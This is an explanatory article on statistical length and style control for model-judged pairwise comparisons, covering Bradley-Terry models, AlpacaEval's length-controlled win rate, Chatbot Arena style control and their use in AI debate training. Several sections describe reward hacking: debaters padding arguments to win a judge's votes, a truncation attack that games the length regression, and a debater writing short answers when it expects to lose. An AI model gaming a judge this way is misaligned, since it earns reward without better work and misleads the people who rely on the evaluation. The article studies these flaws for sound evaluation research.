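# Statistical style control and length adjustment for model-judged argument comparisons

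## How a model judge compares two arguments, and what it means to adjust for style

Style adjustment is a statistical calculation that tries to remove the influence of length, formatting and tone from a judge's choice between two texts. Researchers adopted it for chatbot rankings, in which a language model or a crowd of users picks the better of two answers many thousands of times. An answer can win these comparisons just because it is long or well formatted. The same calculation can be applied wherever a judge compares two texts, including arguments for opposite conclusions, as in AI debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. In a debate, two models argue, a judge picks the winner, and the models can be trained on the verdict.

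The judge may be a person or another language model. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines LLM-as-a-judge as the use of large language models (LLMs) to evaluate things against rules, criteria or preferences set in advance. Such a judge can give a score or answer yes or no, but the natural format for competing arguments is pairwise comparison, in which the judge reads two texts and picks the one that better meets some standard. For example, if Alice argues that a bridge is safe and Bob argues that it is not, the judge chooses between their arguments. Some prompts also allow a tie. The verdict may be a single pick, a probability, or a share of votes if the judge reads the same pair several times.

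### The debate game and its reward

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate for tasks in which a person can no longer tell whether an answer is right. A second system, as capable as the first, looks for the flaw and puts it in terms that the person can check. The simplest version runs as follows:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
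3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. One side's gain is the other's loss, and each debater maximises its own probability of winning.

In one example, two debaters answer a question about where to go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first debater objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to consider everything relevant to the two places, because each debater picks the most damaging objection.

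The proposal assumes that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie, a claim Irving and colleagues call empirical. If the claim holds, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone.

In the 2018 version, the debaters choose what to argue for. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) instead assigns the correct answer to one debater and a wrong one to the other, so one debater always has to defend a falsehood. Irving and colleagues had a human judge in mind, but because human time is expensive, they suggested training a model to predict the human verdict and letting it decide most debates. Recent experiments often use an ordinary language model as the judge.

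Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, use the verdict as a training reward. They train one model in two roles. As Alice, it solves a mathematics problem, and as Bob, it criticises the solution. A weaker, untrained model reads both texts and votes eight times. Alice's reward is r, the share of votes for Alice, and Bob's is 1 − r, so six votes out of eight for Alice give Alice 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Training then makes the model produce more of whatever earned the votes.

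This procedure does not distinguish votes won by evidence from votes won by length. Suppose that two of the eight votes would switch to Bob if he doubled the length of his critique without adding a point. Doubling it would raise his reward from 0.25 to 0.5, as much as finding a real error that moved the same two votes, and it is probably easier to learn. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward by exploiting errors in the judge instead of doing the task better. On a leaderboard, a judge that favours length distorts the ranking of finished models, but in debate training it affects what the next model learns.

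Irving and colleagues hoped that being convincing would mean bringing out subtle points rather than "misleading salesmanship", but they conceded that training a superhuman system to be convincing sounds dangerous. Their remedy is an opponent who can tell the judge that a long speech is padding. This works only if hearing it changes the judge's vote. They note that a human judge may still believe an emotionally convincing point after the other side has exposed a weaker one as misleading. Both sides of a symmetrical debate might learn to write at length, which would cancel out the advantage of length, but there is less reason to expect this when one side writes a solution and the other a critique.

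### Log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model

To subtract the effect of length from a verdict, statisticians need a scale on which effects add up. Percentages do not work, because a debater who already wins 95% of the time cannot gain another 20 points by writing more. Statisticians therefore use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. If the judge prefers Alice's argument in 60 readings out of 100, her odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and her log-odds are about 0.4. Log-odds are zero for an even contest and negative for a debater who loses more often than she wins.

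The logistic function converts log-odds, x, back into a probability:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If Alice leads Bob by 1.0 on the log-odds scale, she wins 73% of the time, and if she leads by 2.0, she wins 88%. The same step in log-odds changes the win probability more in a close debate than in a lopsided one.

The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each competitor a strength, expressed as a single number. The log-odds that one competitor beats another equal the difference between their strengths. If Alice's strength is 1.2 and Bob's is 0.8, the difference is 0.4 and Alice wins 60% of their debates. In practice, a computer estimates the strengths by finding the values that make the recorded wins and losses most probable. If a third debater, Carol, has an estimated strength of 0.3, the model predicts that Alice would beat her 71% of the time,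 even if the two have never met. Only differences matter, so the zero point is a convention. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of votes on a French chatbot comparison site, shifts the strengths so that they sum to zero. Elo ratings, which are used in chess, express strength on a different scale, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning.

The model can compare individual arguments as well as debaters. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to 1,271 arguments on 20 debate topics and estimates a strength for each argument. The effect of a gap in strength also depends on the judge, so *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) multiplies the gap by a sensitivity for each judge. If Alice leads by 0.4, she wins 60% of the verdicts from a judge with a sensitivity of 1 and 77% from a judge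 with a sensitivity of 3. A judge with a sensitivity near zero votes almost at random.

### Length as confounder and as mediator

A style feature is a measurable property of presentation, such as the number of words, of bold phrases or of hedges like "perhaps". It enters the comparison as a difference. If Bob writes 300 words and Alice 100, the feature is 200 words on Bob's side. Style adjustment adds such differences to the Bradley-Terry model:

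log-odds that Alice wins = (Alice's strength − Bob's strength) + c × (Alice's words − Bob's words)

Here c is the style coefficient, the change in log-odds for each additional word. Each additional feature gets its own term of the same kind. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this form of the model and adds a term for the order in which the judge sees the two texts.

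Whether to take the length term out again depends on why length is connected with winning. Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024), in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, a guide for health researchers, distinguish two roles a third variable can play. One is a confounder, which is a common cause of the thing under study and the outcome. Suppose an analyst studies how length affects verdicts. A debater who holds the true answer has more evidence to present, which makes her speech longer, and the evidence also wins votes on its own. Holding the true answer is then a confounder, and a regression that omits it attributes to length votes that the evidence won.

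A mediator is a variable on the path from a cause to its effect. If Bob habitually writes long speeches and their length wins him votes, then length mediates the effect of choosing Bob as debater on the verdict.

Writers on leaderboards call length both a confounder and a mediator. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, treat it as a confounder and admit that the definition is partly a matter of interpretation. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, use both terms. They describe their correction to the AlpacaEval benchmark as removing an indirect effect, the part of a model's success that comes through the length of its answers. This should leave the direct effect of quality.

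Schuler and colleagues warn that statistics usually cannot settle which role a variable plays, so the analyst has to decide from knowledge of the case. This is hard with arguments, because Bob's additional 200 words may be padding or the refutation. Li and colleagues raise a similar doubt about reasoning questions, where setting out the steps may make an answer both longer and better. When the extra words carry substance, adjusting for length also removes substance from the comparison.

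### The smallest example

Suppose an honest debater leads her rival by 0.4 log-odds on substance, but the rival's speech is longer, which lowers her log-odds by 1.0. Her total is 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6, which the logistic function converts to a 35% chance of winning, even though she has the better case. An analyst who knows both numbers can set the length term to zero, as if the speeches were equally long. Her total is then 0.4, which gives her a 60% chance of winning.

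The arithmetic assumes that the analyst knows the 0.4 and the 1.0 separately, but the judge supplies only the 35%. The same 35% would arise if the honest debater were behind by 0.2 on substance and lost another 0.4 to length. Setting the length term to zero would then bring her to only 45%. Choosing between these splits requires other information. Xu and colleagues prove that more comparisons of the same texts do not provide it when every text has its own quality and style.

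The analyst also can't start from one debate, because a single pick, or eight votes out of eight, corresponds to infinite log-odds, and subtracting 1.0 from infinity changes nothing. The analyst has to estimate the coefficient from many verdicts together, and it describes an average over them.

### Three questions that an adjustment may answer

A ranking needs an average. Li and colleagues motivate their method with a model that gives correct but terse answers and another that is weaker on substance but writes long, flowery, well-formatted ones. They want each model's score to reflect its strength after adjusting for length. In debate, the corresponding question is which debater is stronger on average. Khan and colleagues have both debaters argue both answers, then measure each debater's persuasiveness by how often the judge picks its side. This measure doesn't require knowing which answers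 are correct.

Which argument in a pair is better depends on what "better" means. The corpus used in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* contains separate human judgements of logical quality (roughly, whether the reasoning holds), rhetorical quality (whether the argument persuades) and dialectical quality (whether it helps to resolve the dispute). A confident tone is arguably part of rhetorical quality, but it is a distraction when judging logic. Removing its effect could therefore improve a measure of logical quality while making a measure of rhetorical quality less accurate.

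Using debate for supervision requires finding out which answer is true. Khan and colleagues measure this separately as judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer. They can compute it only because they have the answer key. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the judge has to decide whether Alice's final answer is correct, regardless of the quality of her reasoning.

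A style correction can rank the debaters correctly and still favour false answers. Suppose two equally able debaters, one wordy and one terse, meet twice. In the first debate, the wordy one defends the truth and her extra words are evidence. In the second, she defends a falsehood and her extra words are padding, which the judge rewards heavily. Positive numbers favour the wordy debater.

| | First debate: wordy side is right | Second debate: wordy side is wrong | Average |
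|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Reward for style | 0 | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Log-odds before correction | +0.6 (65%, truth favoured) | +1.4 (80%, falsehood favoured) | +1.0 |
| After subtracting 1.0 from each | −0.4 (40%, falsehood favoured) | +0.4 (60%, falsehood favoured) | 0 |

The subtraction correctly ranks the two debaters as equal, but it leaves the false answer ahead in both debates, when before it was ahead in only one. The correction is too large in the first debate and too small in the second, and the two errors cancel out only in the average.

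Even a correction that fitted each debate exactly would leave the judge's assessment of the substance, which can be wrong. A judge without access to the source text may treat an invented quotation as strong evidence. So the 60% in the smallest example is the rate at which the judge would pick the honest debater at equal length, not the probability that her answer is true.

### Acting before the verdict or after it

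Regression adjusts for style after the judge has given its verdicts. The other option is to restrict what the debaters may write before the judge reads anything. Irving and colleagues wanted short statements from the start, and Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues set word limits. If two speeches have the same length, the length term is zero and nobody has to estimate its coefficient. But a limit changes the debate and may cut evidence that the judge needed. A regression does not change the speeches, and an analyst can run it on old records and revise it later, but the result depends on the assumed split between substance and style.

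Some features suit one approach better than the other. The organiser of a debate controls the order of the texts, and Khan and colleagues run each judgement twice, once in each order. Length is also easy to cap. Confidence is harder to regulate, because a debater may have good reason to say how sure she is. When an argument combines several pieces of weak evidence, Irving and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. A regression can adjust for the number of certainty words and hedges, but it will treat a justified "certainly" the same as an unjustified one.

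## Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark for chatbots that grew out of work on Alpaca, a language model from Stanford. It has 805 instructions of the kind that people typed into Alpaca's public demo. The tested model and a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, reads the two answers in random order and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

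AlpacaEval's designers randomised the order of the answers but did not adjust for length, because the human annotators they studied also preferred longer answers. This became a problem once developers competed for places on the leaderboard. Dubois and colleagues measured the effect by changing only the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers when asked to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. The regression method for model judges began with their remedy, the length-controlled win rate.

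### The regression

The method asks what the judge would prefer if the two answers had the same length. Nobody observes those verdicts, so the method estimates them from verdicts on answers of unequal length. For model m, baseline b and instruction x, the regression is:

log-odds that m wins = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(length difference ÷ its standard deviation) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x

The difference θ_m − θ_b is the gap in strength between the two models, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

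The middle term is for length. The regression divides the difference in length by its standard deviation, a measure of how much that difference usually varies, and then applies the function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. A difference of one standard deviation becomes 0.76, two become 0.96 and three become 0.995. The advantage of length therefore levels off and can never exceed φ, the style coefficient. In a linear model, by contrast, the thousandth extra word counts for as much as the first. (Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard based on votes by users, normalises length differently.)

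The last term accounts for models being better at some instructions than others. γ_x describes how difficult instruction x is for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b describes how strongly the comparison between the two models depends on that difficulty. If the baseline is much better at coding than at other tasks, this term keeps the regression from attributing the tested model's extra losses on coding instructions to the length of its code.

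To get the corrected win rate, the analyst drops the length term, converts what remains into a probability for each instruction, and averages:

corrected win rate = 100 × average over x of logistic(θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x)

Suppose a model trails the baseline by 0.4 in strength, φ is 1.0, and the model's answer to some instruction is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. If the instruction term is zero, the log-odds are −0.4 + 0.76 = 0.36, and the model wins 59% of the time. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.4, and the model wins 40% of the time.

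Dubois and colleagues fit the regression in two stages. They first estimate the difficulty of every instruction from all models together. Then they hold those values fixed and estimate the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the old models' scores. For 120 models, the procedure estimates 1,165 numbers from 96,600 verdicts, which is plenty of data overall. But each model has its own length coefficient, φ, which can be estimated only from whether that model wins more often, across its 805 comparisons, on the instructions where it happens to write more.

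### Length as a mediator

Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator because the choice of model affects how long the answers are. They want to measure a controlled direct effect, which is the effect of changing a cause while holding the mediator at a chosen value. Here the cause is the model, the outcome is the verdict, and the chosen value is a length difference of zero. A different value would give a different result. If the analyst held every answer at one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, each model's log-odds would rise by 0.76 times its own φ, and two models with different values of φ might swap ranks. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that comparing models at equal length is a simplifying assumption.

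"Direct" here means only that the effect doesn't pass through length. If the judge prefers bulleted lists, a model that writes many of them keeps that advantage unless the analyst adds a term for lists. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding such terms for other biases but test only length.

The choice of model does not affect an instruction's difficulty, so difficulty is not a mediator. The regression includes it mainly to reduce unexplained variation. Including it can also keep the regression from overstating the effect of length, since some instructions may both invite long answers and suit the tested model. However, the term captures only one kind of difficulty, so a model that writes more where it knows more can still lose some credit for its knowledge.

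### Identity and symmetry

Dubois and colleagues wanted to preserve two properties of a raw win rate, identity and symmetry. Identity means that a model compared with itself scores 50%. Symmetry means that if Alice's model beats Bob's 60% of the time, Bob's beats Alice's 40% of the time.

The regression has both properties. When a model is compared with itself on the same answers, the differences in strength, length and ψ are all zero, so the log-odds are zero and the probability is 50%. Swapping the two models reverses the sign of every difference. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), the length term also changes sign, and so do the log-odds. The logistic function turns log-odds of −z into one minus the probability for z, so the two win rates add up to 100%. An extra style feature preserves both properties if its term also changes sign when the models are swapped, as a difference in the number of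 bold phrases would.

Because the scores are still ordinary win rates, the fitted regression can also predict the win rate between any two models on the leaderboard, with either as the baseline.

### What the correction changes

The verbosity prompts give the most direct test, because each row below shows one model under three instructions about style. Dubois and colleagues report these win rates, in per cent:

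| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: corrected | Standard: raw | Standard: corrected | Verbose: raw | Verbose: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
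| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

Length control lowers the paper's summary measure, the standard deviation across the three prompts relative to the model's score, from about 25% to 10%. The improvement varies by model: the gap between concise and verbose answers shrinks from 1.80 to 0.39 in log-odds for GPT-4 Turbo and almost disappears for Mixtral. For the older GPT-4 it shrinks only from 1.07 to 0.62, and for Alpaca it grows slightly, from 0.38 to 0.44.

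The remaining gap may be residual bias, or the concise answers may really be worse. The concise prompt included an instruction to keep all the necessary information, but a weak model may leave some out. Nobody scored the content separately, so the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

On the leaderboard, the correction mostly helped proprietary models, whose answers tended to be shorter. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 1,140 characters per answer, against 2,049 for the baseline. Its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, and it moved up 20 places. An open model called Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM averaged 2,521 characters, and its win rate fell from 33.2% to 29.7%, just below GPT-4's. Dubois and colleagues consider these changes consistent with the hypothesis that developers of open models had exploited the judge's preference for length.

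### Two simpler corrections and the truncation attack

Others had already proposed simpler corrections, such as the length-balanced win rate. It splits the instructions into those where the model wrote more than the baseline and those where it wrote less, computes a win rate for each group, and averages the two. This is easy to understand, but a small group counts as much as a large one. If a model wrote less than the baseline on only five instructions, changing one of those five verdicts moves the final score by 10 points.

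A length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length. This loses the symmetry of a win rate, because the two models' rates no longer always add up to 100%. For example, if a model wins 70% and the formula divides this by 1.2 because its answers are long, its rate becomes 58%. The baseline's 30% is divided by 0.8 and becomes 38%, so the total is 96%.

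Dubois and colleagues compared the methods on three measures. Correlation with Chatbot Arena is the rank correlation between a method's leaderboard and Chatbot Arena's, where 1 means an identical order. Sensitivity to prompts is the relative variation across concise, standard and verbose prompts. The last column shows how many points a deliberate attack on the metric gains.

| Method | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Sensitivity to prompts | Gain from attack |
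|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The attack cuts GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The truncated answers lose, so the raw win rate is only 3.7%. But in the resulting data, the model wins whenever its answer is about as long as the baseline's and loses whenever it is short. A regression without any safeguard attributes the losses to length, predicts that the model would do well at equal length, and raises the win rate to 25.9%.

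The length-balanced rate is even easier to game. The attacker leaves only selected winners in the group of longer answers, and that group counts for half of the score however small it is.

As a safeguard, Dubois and colleagues add regularisation, a penalty on large values of φ during fitting. The regression can attribute losses to a weak model or to a large effect of length. Because the penalty discourages large length effects, the regression attributes losses to the model first and uses length only to explain what remains. The attacker's score falls to 12.2%, which is still more than three times the raw figure. They report that the penalty has no perceptible effect on non-adversarial models.

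A debater could produce the same kind of record by writing two words whenever it expected to lose. The regression assumes that length doesn't depend on the expected verdict, and a debater that knows about the correction has a reason to violate that assumption.

### Models that never write short answers

A more basic problem arises even without cheating. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that AlpacaEval does not check an assumption called positivity, which means that every kind of subject in a study has some chance of receiving each treatment. For length, this requires every model to write some long answers and some short ones. If a model always writes more than the baseline, there is no data on how the judge would rate it at equal length, so the regression has to extrapolate.

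The extrapolation can be badly wrong. Suppose that all of a model's answers are between two and three standard deviations longer than the baseline's, and that it wins 62% of the time, which is about 0.5 in log-odds. After tanh, the length feature lies between 0.96 and 0.995 for every instruction, so it is nearly constant. The model could be 0.5 stronger than the baseline with length having no effect, which gives a corrected win rate of 62%. It could also be 0.5 weaker with length adding 1.0, which fits the record almost equally well but gives a corrected win rate of 38%.

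Regularisation breaks the tie in favour of the smaller φ. The penalty that limits the truncation attack is therefore also likely to inflate the estimated quality of a model that is always verbose.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect that something like this happened in their own experiments. They trained versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct using different data and methods, and tested each on AlpacaEval and on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers. One version, trained to imitate a stronger model's answers, wrote answers that were 1,883 characters longer on average. Its length-controlled win rate rose by 7.0 points, but it gained at best 2.5 points on the June 2024 edition of MixEval-Hard. Their best version gained 7.7 points on MixEval-Hard with answers only 520 characters longer, but its length-controlled win rate rose by 5.1 points.

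They say only that positivity may be violated, and the two benchmarks also measure different things. Extreme length also does not always inflate the score. Another version in the same experiments wrote 12,669 more characters per answer and lost 22.3 points on the length-controlled metric.

They suggest prompting a model for shorter or longer answers when its natural ones are all longer or all shorter than the answers they are compared with. The verbosity prompts of Dubois and colleagues would provide such data, although an answer that is short because the prompt asked for brevity may differ from a naturally short one in more than length. In debate, the problem would arise if one debater always filled its word limit and the other always wrote much less.

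### How researchers use it in 2025 and 2026

Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software vendor's guide, says the leaderboard's last official snapshot is from December 2024 and includes none of the frontier models of 2026. But papers on training methods continued to use the metric. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) calls AlpacaEval 2.0 a leading benchmark and reports the length-controlled win rate because it correlates with Chatbot Arena. *SP^2DPO* (2026) reports both the raw and length-controlled win rates.

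Researchers have also applied the regression to other tasks. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it for answers tailored to individual users. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) uses it for translations, where the corrected win rate stays within one or two points of the raw one. That paper sets a practical minimum of about 400 items per comparison and reports raw win rates when there are fewer. That minimum would be hard to reach for each pair of debaters in many debate experiments.

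The length correction subtracts only the votes that the regression attributes to length, so a longer answer keeps its score if the extra length had no effect on the judge. A large drop means either that padding had won votes or that the regression wrongly attributed to length the votes won by useful content. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes a model that did poorly on AlpacaEval 2 after training on the preferences of a GPT-4o judge. Its answers were about 200 characters longer than those of the model it was compared with, and the paper concludes that the length correction probably penalised it. The correction would have done so only if the regression attributed some of the model's votes to those extra characters.

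Developers can also raise the corrected score without making answers longer. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a method that includes a length adjustment in the training objective. The 8-billion-parameter model's length-controlled win rate rose from 22.9% to 51.7%, which puts it slightly ahead of GPT-4 Turbo. Its answers averaged 1,878 characters, so length does not explain the result. The small model still seems unlikely to be the better assistant in general. AlpacaEval was the only benchmark in the study, its instructions are fairly simple, and training may have reinforced other features that make the judge more likely to pick an answer.

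In the most informative recent check, *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran AlpacaEval's instructions with newer models and three newer judges. He controlled for length in two ways. The first was a logistic regression for each model, evaluated at zero length difference. The second kept only the instructions where the model's answer was within 25% of the baseline's length, which requires no assumption about the shape of the length effect but discards data.

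Correcting for length did not change the order of some pairs of models. All three judges preferred Qwen3-Next-80B to the larger Qwen3-235B before and after both corrections, even though Qwen3-Next-80B wrote longer answers. For other pairs, the order depended on whether and how length was corrected. On raw win rates, every judge put Qwen3-235B ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were 43% shorter. After correction, the order varied with the judge and the method, and two judges preferred Claude Opus 4.5 on the instructions with answers of similar length. Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge preferred Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to Gemini 2.5 Flash on the matched instructions, but the regression reversed the order, with 86.3% for Flash and 85.4% for Flash-Lite.

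Ayyagari also notes that length control changes the aggregate win rate but not the individual verdicts. His main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a different verdict on about 5% of AlpacaEval items when he repeated an identical request, and adjusting for length could not affect this inconsistency.

### What agreement with human voters can validate

The main evidence that the correction improves the ranking is that it raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Dubois and colleagues tested whether this increase could be chance using a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data. They obtained p = 0.07, which is suggestive but misses the usual threshold of 0.05. LMSYS (2024), the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, found a correlation of 0.91 for the length-controlled metric among 20 top models. A lower figure is unsurprising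 there, since models of similar strength are harder to rank. LMSYS was also presenting its own competing benchmark, which reached 0.94.

Dubois and colleagues call Chatbot Arena a silver standard and concede that its users may attend to surface features. Figures from the AlpacaEval documentation suggest that this is a serious concern for human judges in general. When two answers differed by more than 30 characters, crowd workers preferred the longer one 64% of the time, compared with 68% for an early GPT-4 judge. Always picking the longer answer matched the majority of annotators on 62.2% of items, while a single human annotator agreed with the others on 65.7%. According to the documentation, crowd workers also often favour style over factual accuracy.

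The same rule ranks models very poorly. Its ranking had a correlation of only 0.27 with the human ranking, although this was measured on just nine models. Agreeing with humans on individual items is therefore different from agreeing with them on rankings. The 0.98 correlation measures agreement on rankings, so it doesn't establish that the judge picks the better of two particular answers, as judging a debate requires.

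Comparing model judges with human annotators can still reveal that the judges prefer length more than people do. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of such judges, the judges picked the longer response in 68.7% of the cases where annotators saw a tie and the judge did not. But two of the judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured length about two points less than the annotators did. The comparison cannot show whether those two are nearly unbiased or share most of a human bias.

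If voters share part of the bias, agreement with them can favour the wrong correction. Suppose a terse model is better than a wordy one by 0.2 log-odds on substance, but human voters add 0.5 for the wordy model's length and the model judge adds 1.0. The wordy model then leads by 0.3 among the voters and by 0.8 with the judge. Subtracting the full 1.0 from the judge's verdict correctly puts the terse model ahead by 0.2. Subtracting only 0.5 leaves the wordy model ahead by 0.3, which is wrong but matches the voters, so anyone choosing a correction by its agreement with Chatbot Arena would pick this one.

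## Style control on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

On Chatbot Arena, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for the better one. The research group LMSYS launched the site in 2023, and the company Arena, formerly LMArena, now runs it. The judges are people, but their votes raise the same problem as AlpacaEval's model judge. In August 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small model, shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many users considered much better. *Does style matter?*, an LMSYS blog post by Li and colleagues, introduced style control to measure how much presentation contributes to such results.

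### Adding style to the regression

The ordinary leaderboard is a Bradley-Terry model, fitted by logistic regression. Li and colleagues add four style features. One is length in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The others are the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists in Markdown, the markup that chat sites turn into formatted text. For each vote:

log-odds that the left answer wins = (β_left − β_right) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

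Each β is the strength of a model, each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and each γ is the style coefficient for that feature. The computer estimates all of them together by minimising the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −(1/n) × sum over votes of [y × ln p + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

Here n is the number of votes, y is 1 if the left answer won and 0 if it lost, and p is the predicted probability that it wins. If the left answer won, the vote adds 0.22 to the sum when the prediction was 80% and 1.61 when it was 20%. The style-controlled leaderboard ranks the models by β alone.

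Chatbot Arena uses the same four style coefficients for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each. Sharing coefficients helps when a model always writes long answers, because the length effect can still be estimated from other models' answers. But sharing assumes that voters reward an extra paragraph equally whether it contains padding or evidence.

Li and colleagues measure each difference relative to the total:

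z = normalised value of (A − B) ÷ (A + B)

The fraction is the difference in length divided by the combined length. If one answer has 520 tokens and the other 500, it is 20 ÷ 1,020, or about 0.02. If they have 40 and 20 tokens, it is 20 ÷ 60, or about 0.33. AlpacaEval's tanh formula would give both pairs the same value, because both differ by 20 tokens. The fraction depends only on the ratio of the lengths, so 400 tokens against 200 also gives 0.33.

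This works less well for rare features. One header against none gives a fraction of 1, and so do 20 against none. If neither answer has a header, the fraction is 0 ÷ 0, so the analyst has to set it to zero by convention.

### How much each feature counts

After computing the fractions, Li and colleagues standardise them, so each coefficient gives the change in log-odds for one standard deviation. LMSYS published these values:

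| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length affects the outcome more than Markdown formatting does. In an otherwise even contest, an answer that is one standard deviation longer wins 56% of the time, while an answer that is one standard deviation higher on all three Markdown features wins 52% of the time. If a model's answers are typically one standard deviation longer than its opponents', the length correction lowers its score by about 43 points on the Elo scale.

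The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression includes length. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so a regression without length attributes some of length's effect to lists. A debate analyst who counted only quotations or bullet points would have the same problem.

The size of the length coefficient also depends on which other features the regression includes. *What Wins a Vote?* applied style control to about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a French government-backed site. Length had the largest coefficient when the regression contained only length and formatting. That coefficient shrank when the regression also included measures of language that overlap with length, such as vocabulary variety. In the final regression, one standard deviation of extra length went with 8% higher odds of winning, compared with 11% for bold text and 17% for vocabulary variety. These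 percentages are not directly comparable with LMSYS's coefficients because the two studies scale their features differently.

### Which models rose and fell

LMSYS also published rankings with different sets of style terms. Models can share a rank when the data cannot separate them.

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
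| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell furthest, while Claude 3 Opus rose six places. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, and Grok-2-mini fell from fifth to 13th. The post describes Llama 3.1 405B as rising substantially. With both controls, however, it stayed sixth overall and gained only one place on hard prompts.

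Claude 3 Opus gained more from the Markdown correction than from the length correction, even though length has the larger coefficient. The effect on a model's rank depends on both the coefficient and how unusual the model's style is. Claude 3 Opus probably used much less formatting than its rivals but wrote responses closer to theirs in length.

### Quality removed along with style

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational, and their example of worked steps in reasoning answers shows how such an analysis can go wrong. Suppose voters don't care about length but reward worked steps, because the steps catch mistakes. If showing the steps adds 0.3 to an answer's log-odds and always makes it one standard deviation longer, the regression's length coefficient will be 0.3. Style control will then remove the credit models earned by checking their work. Li and colleagues say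 they want to run randomised trials that vary length and formatting directly.

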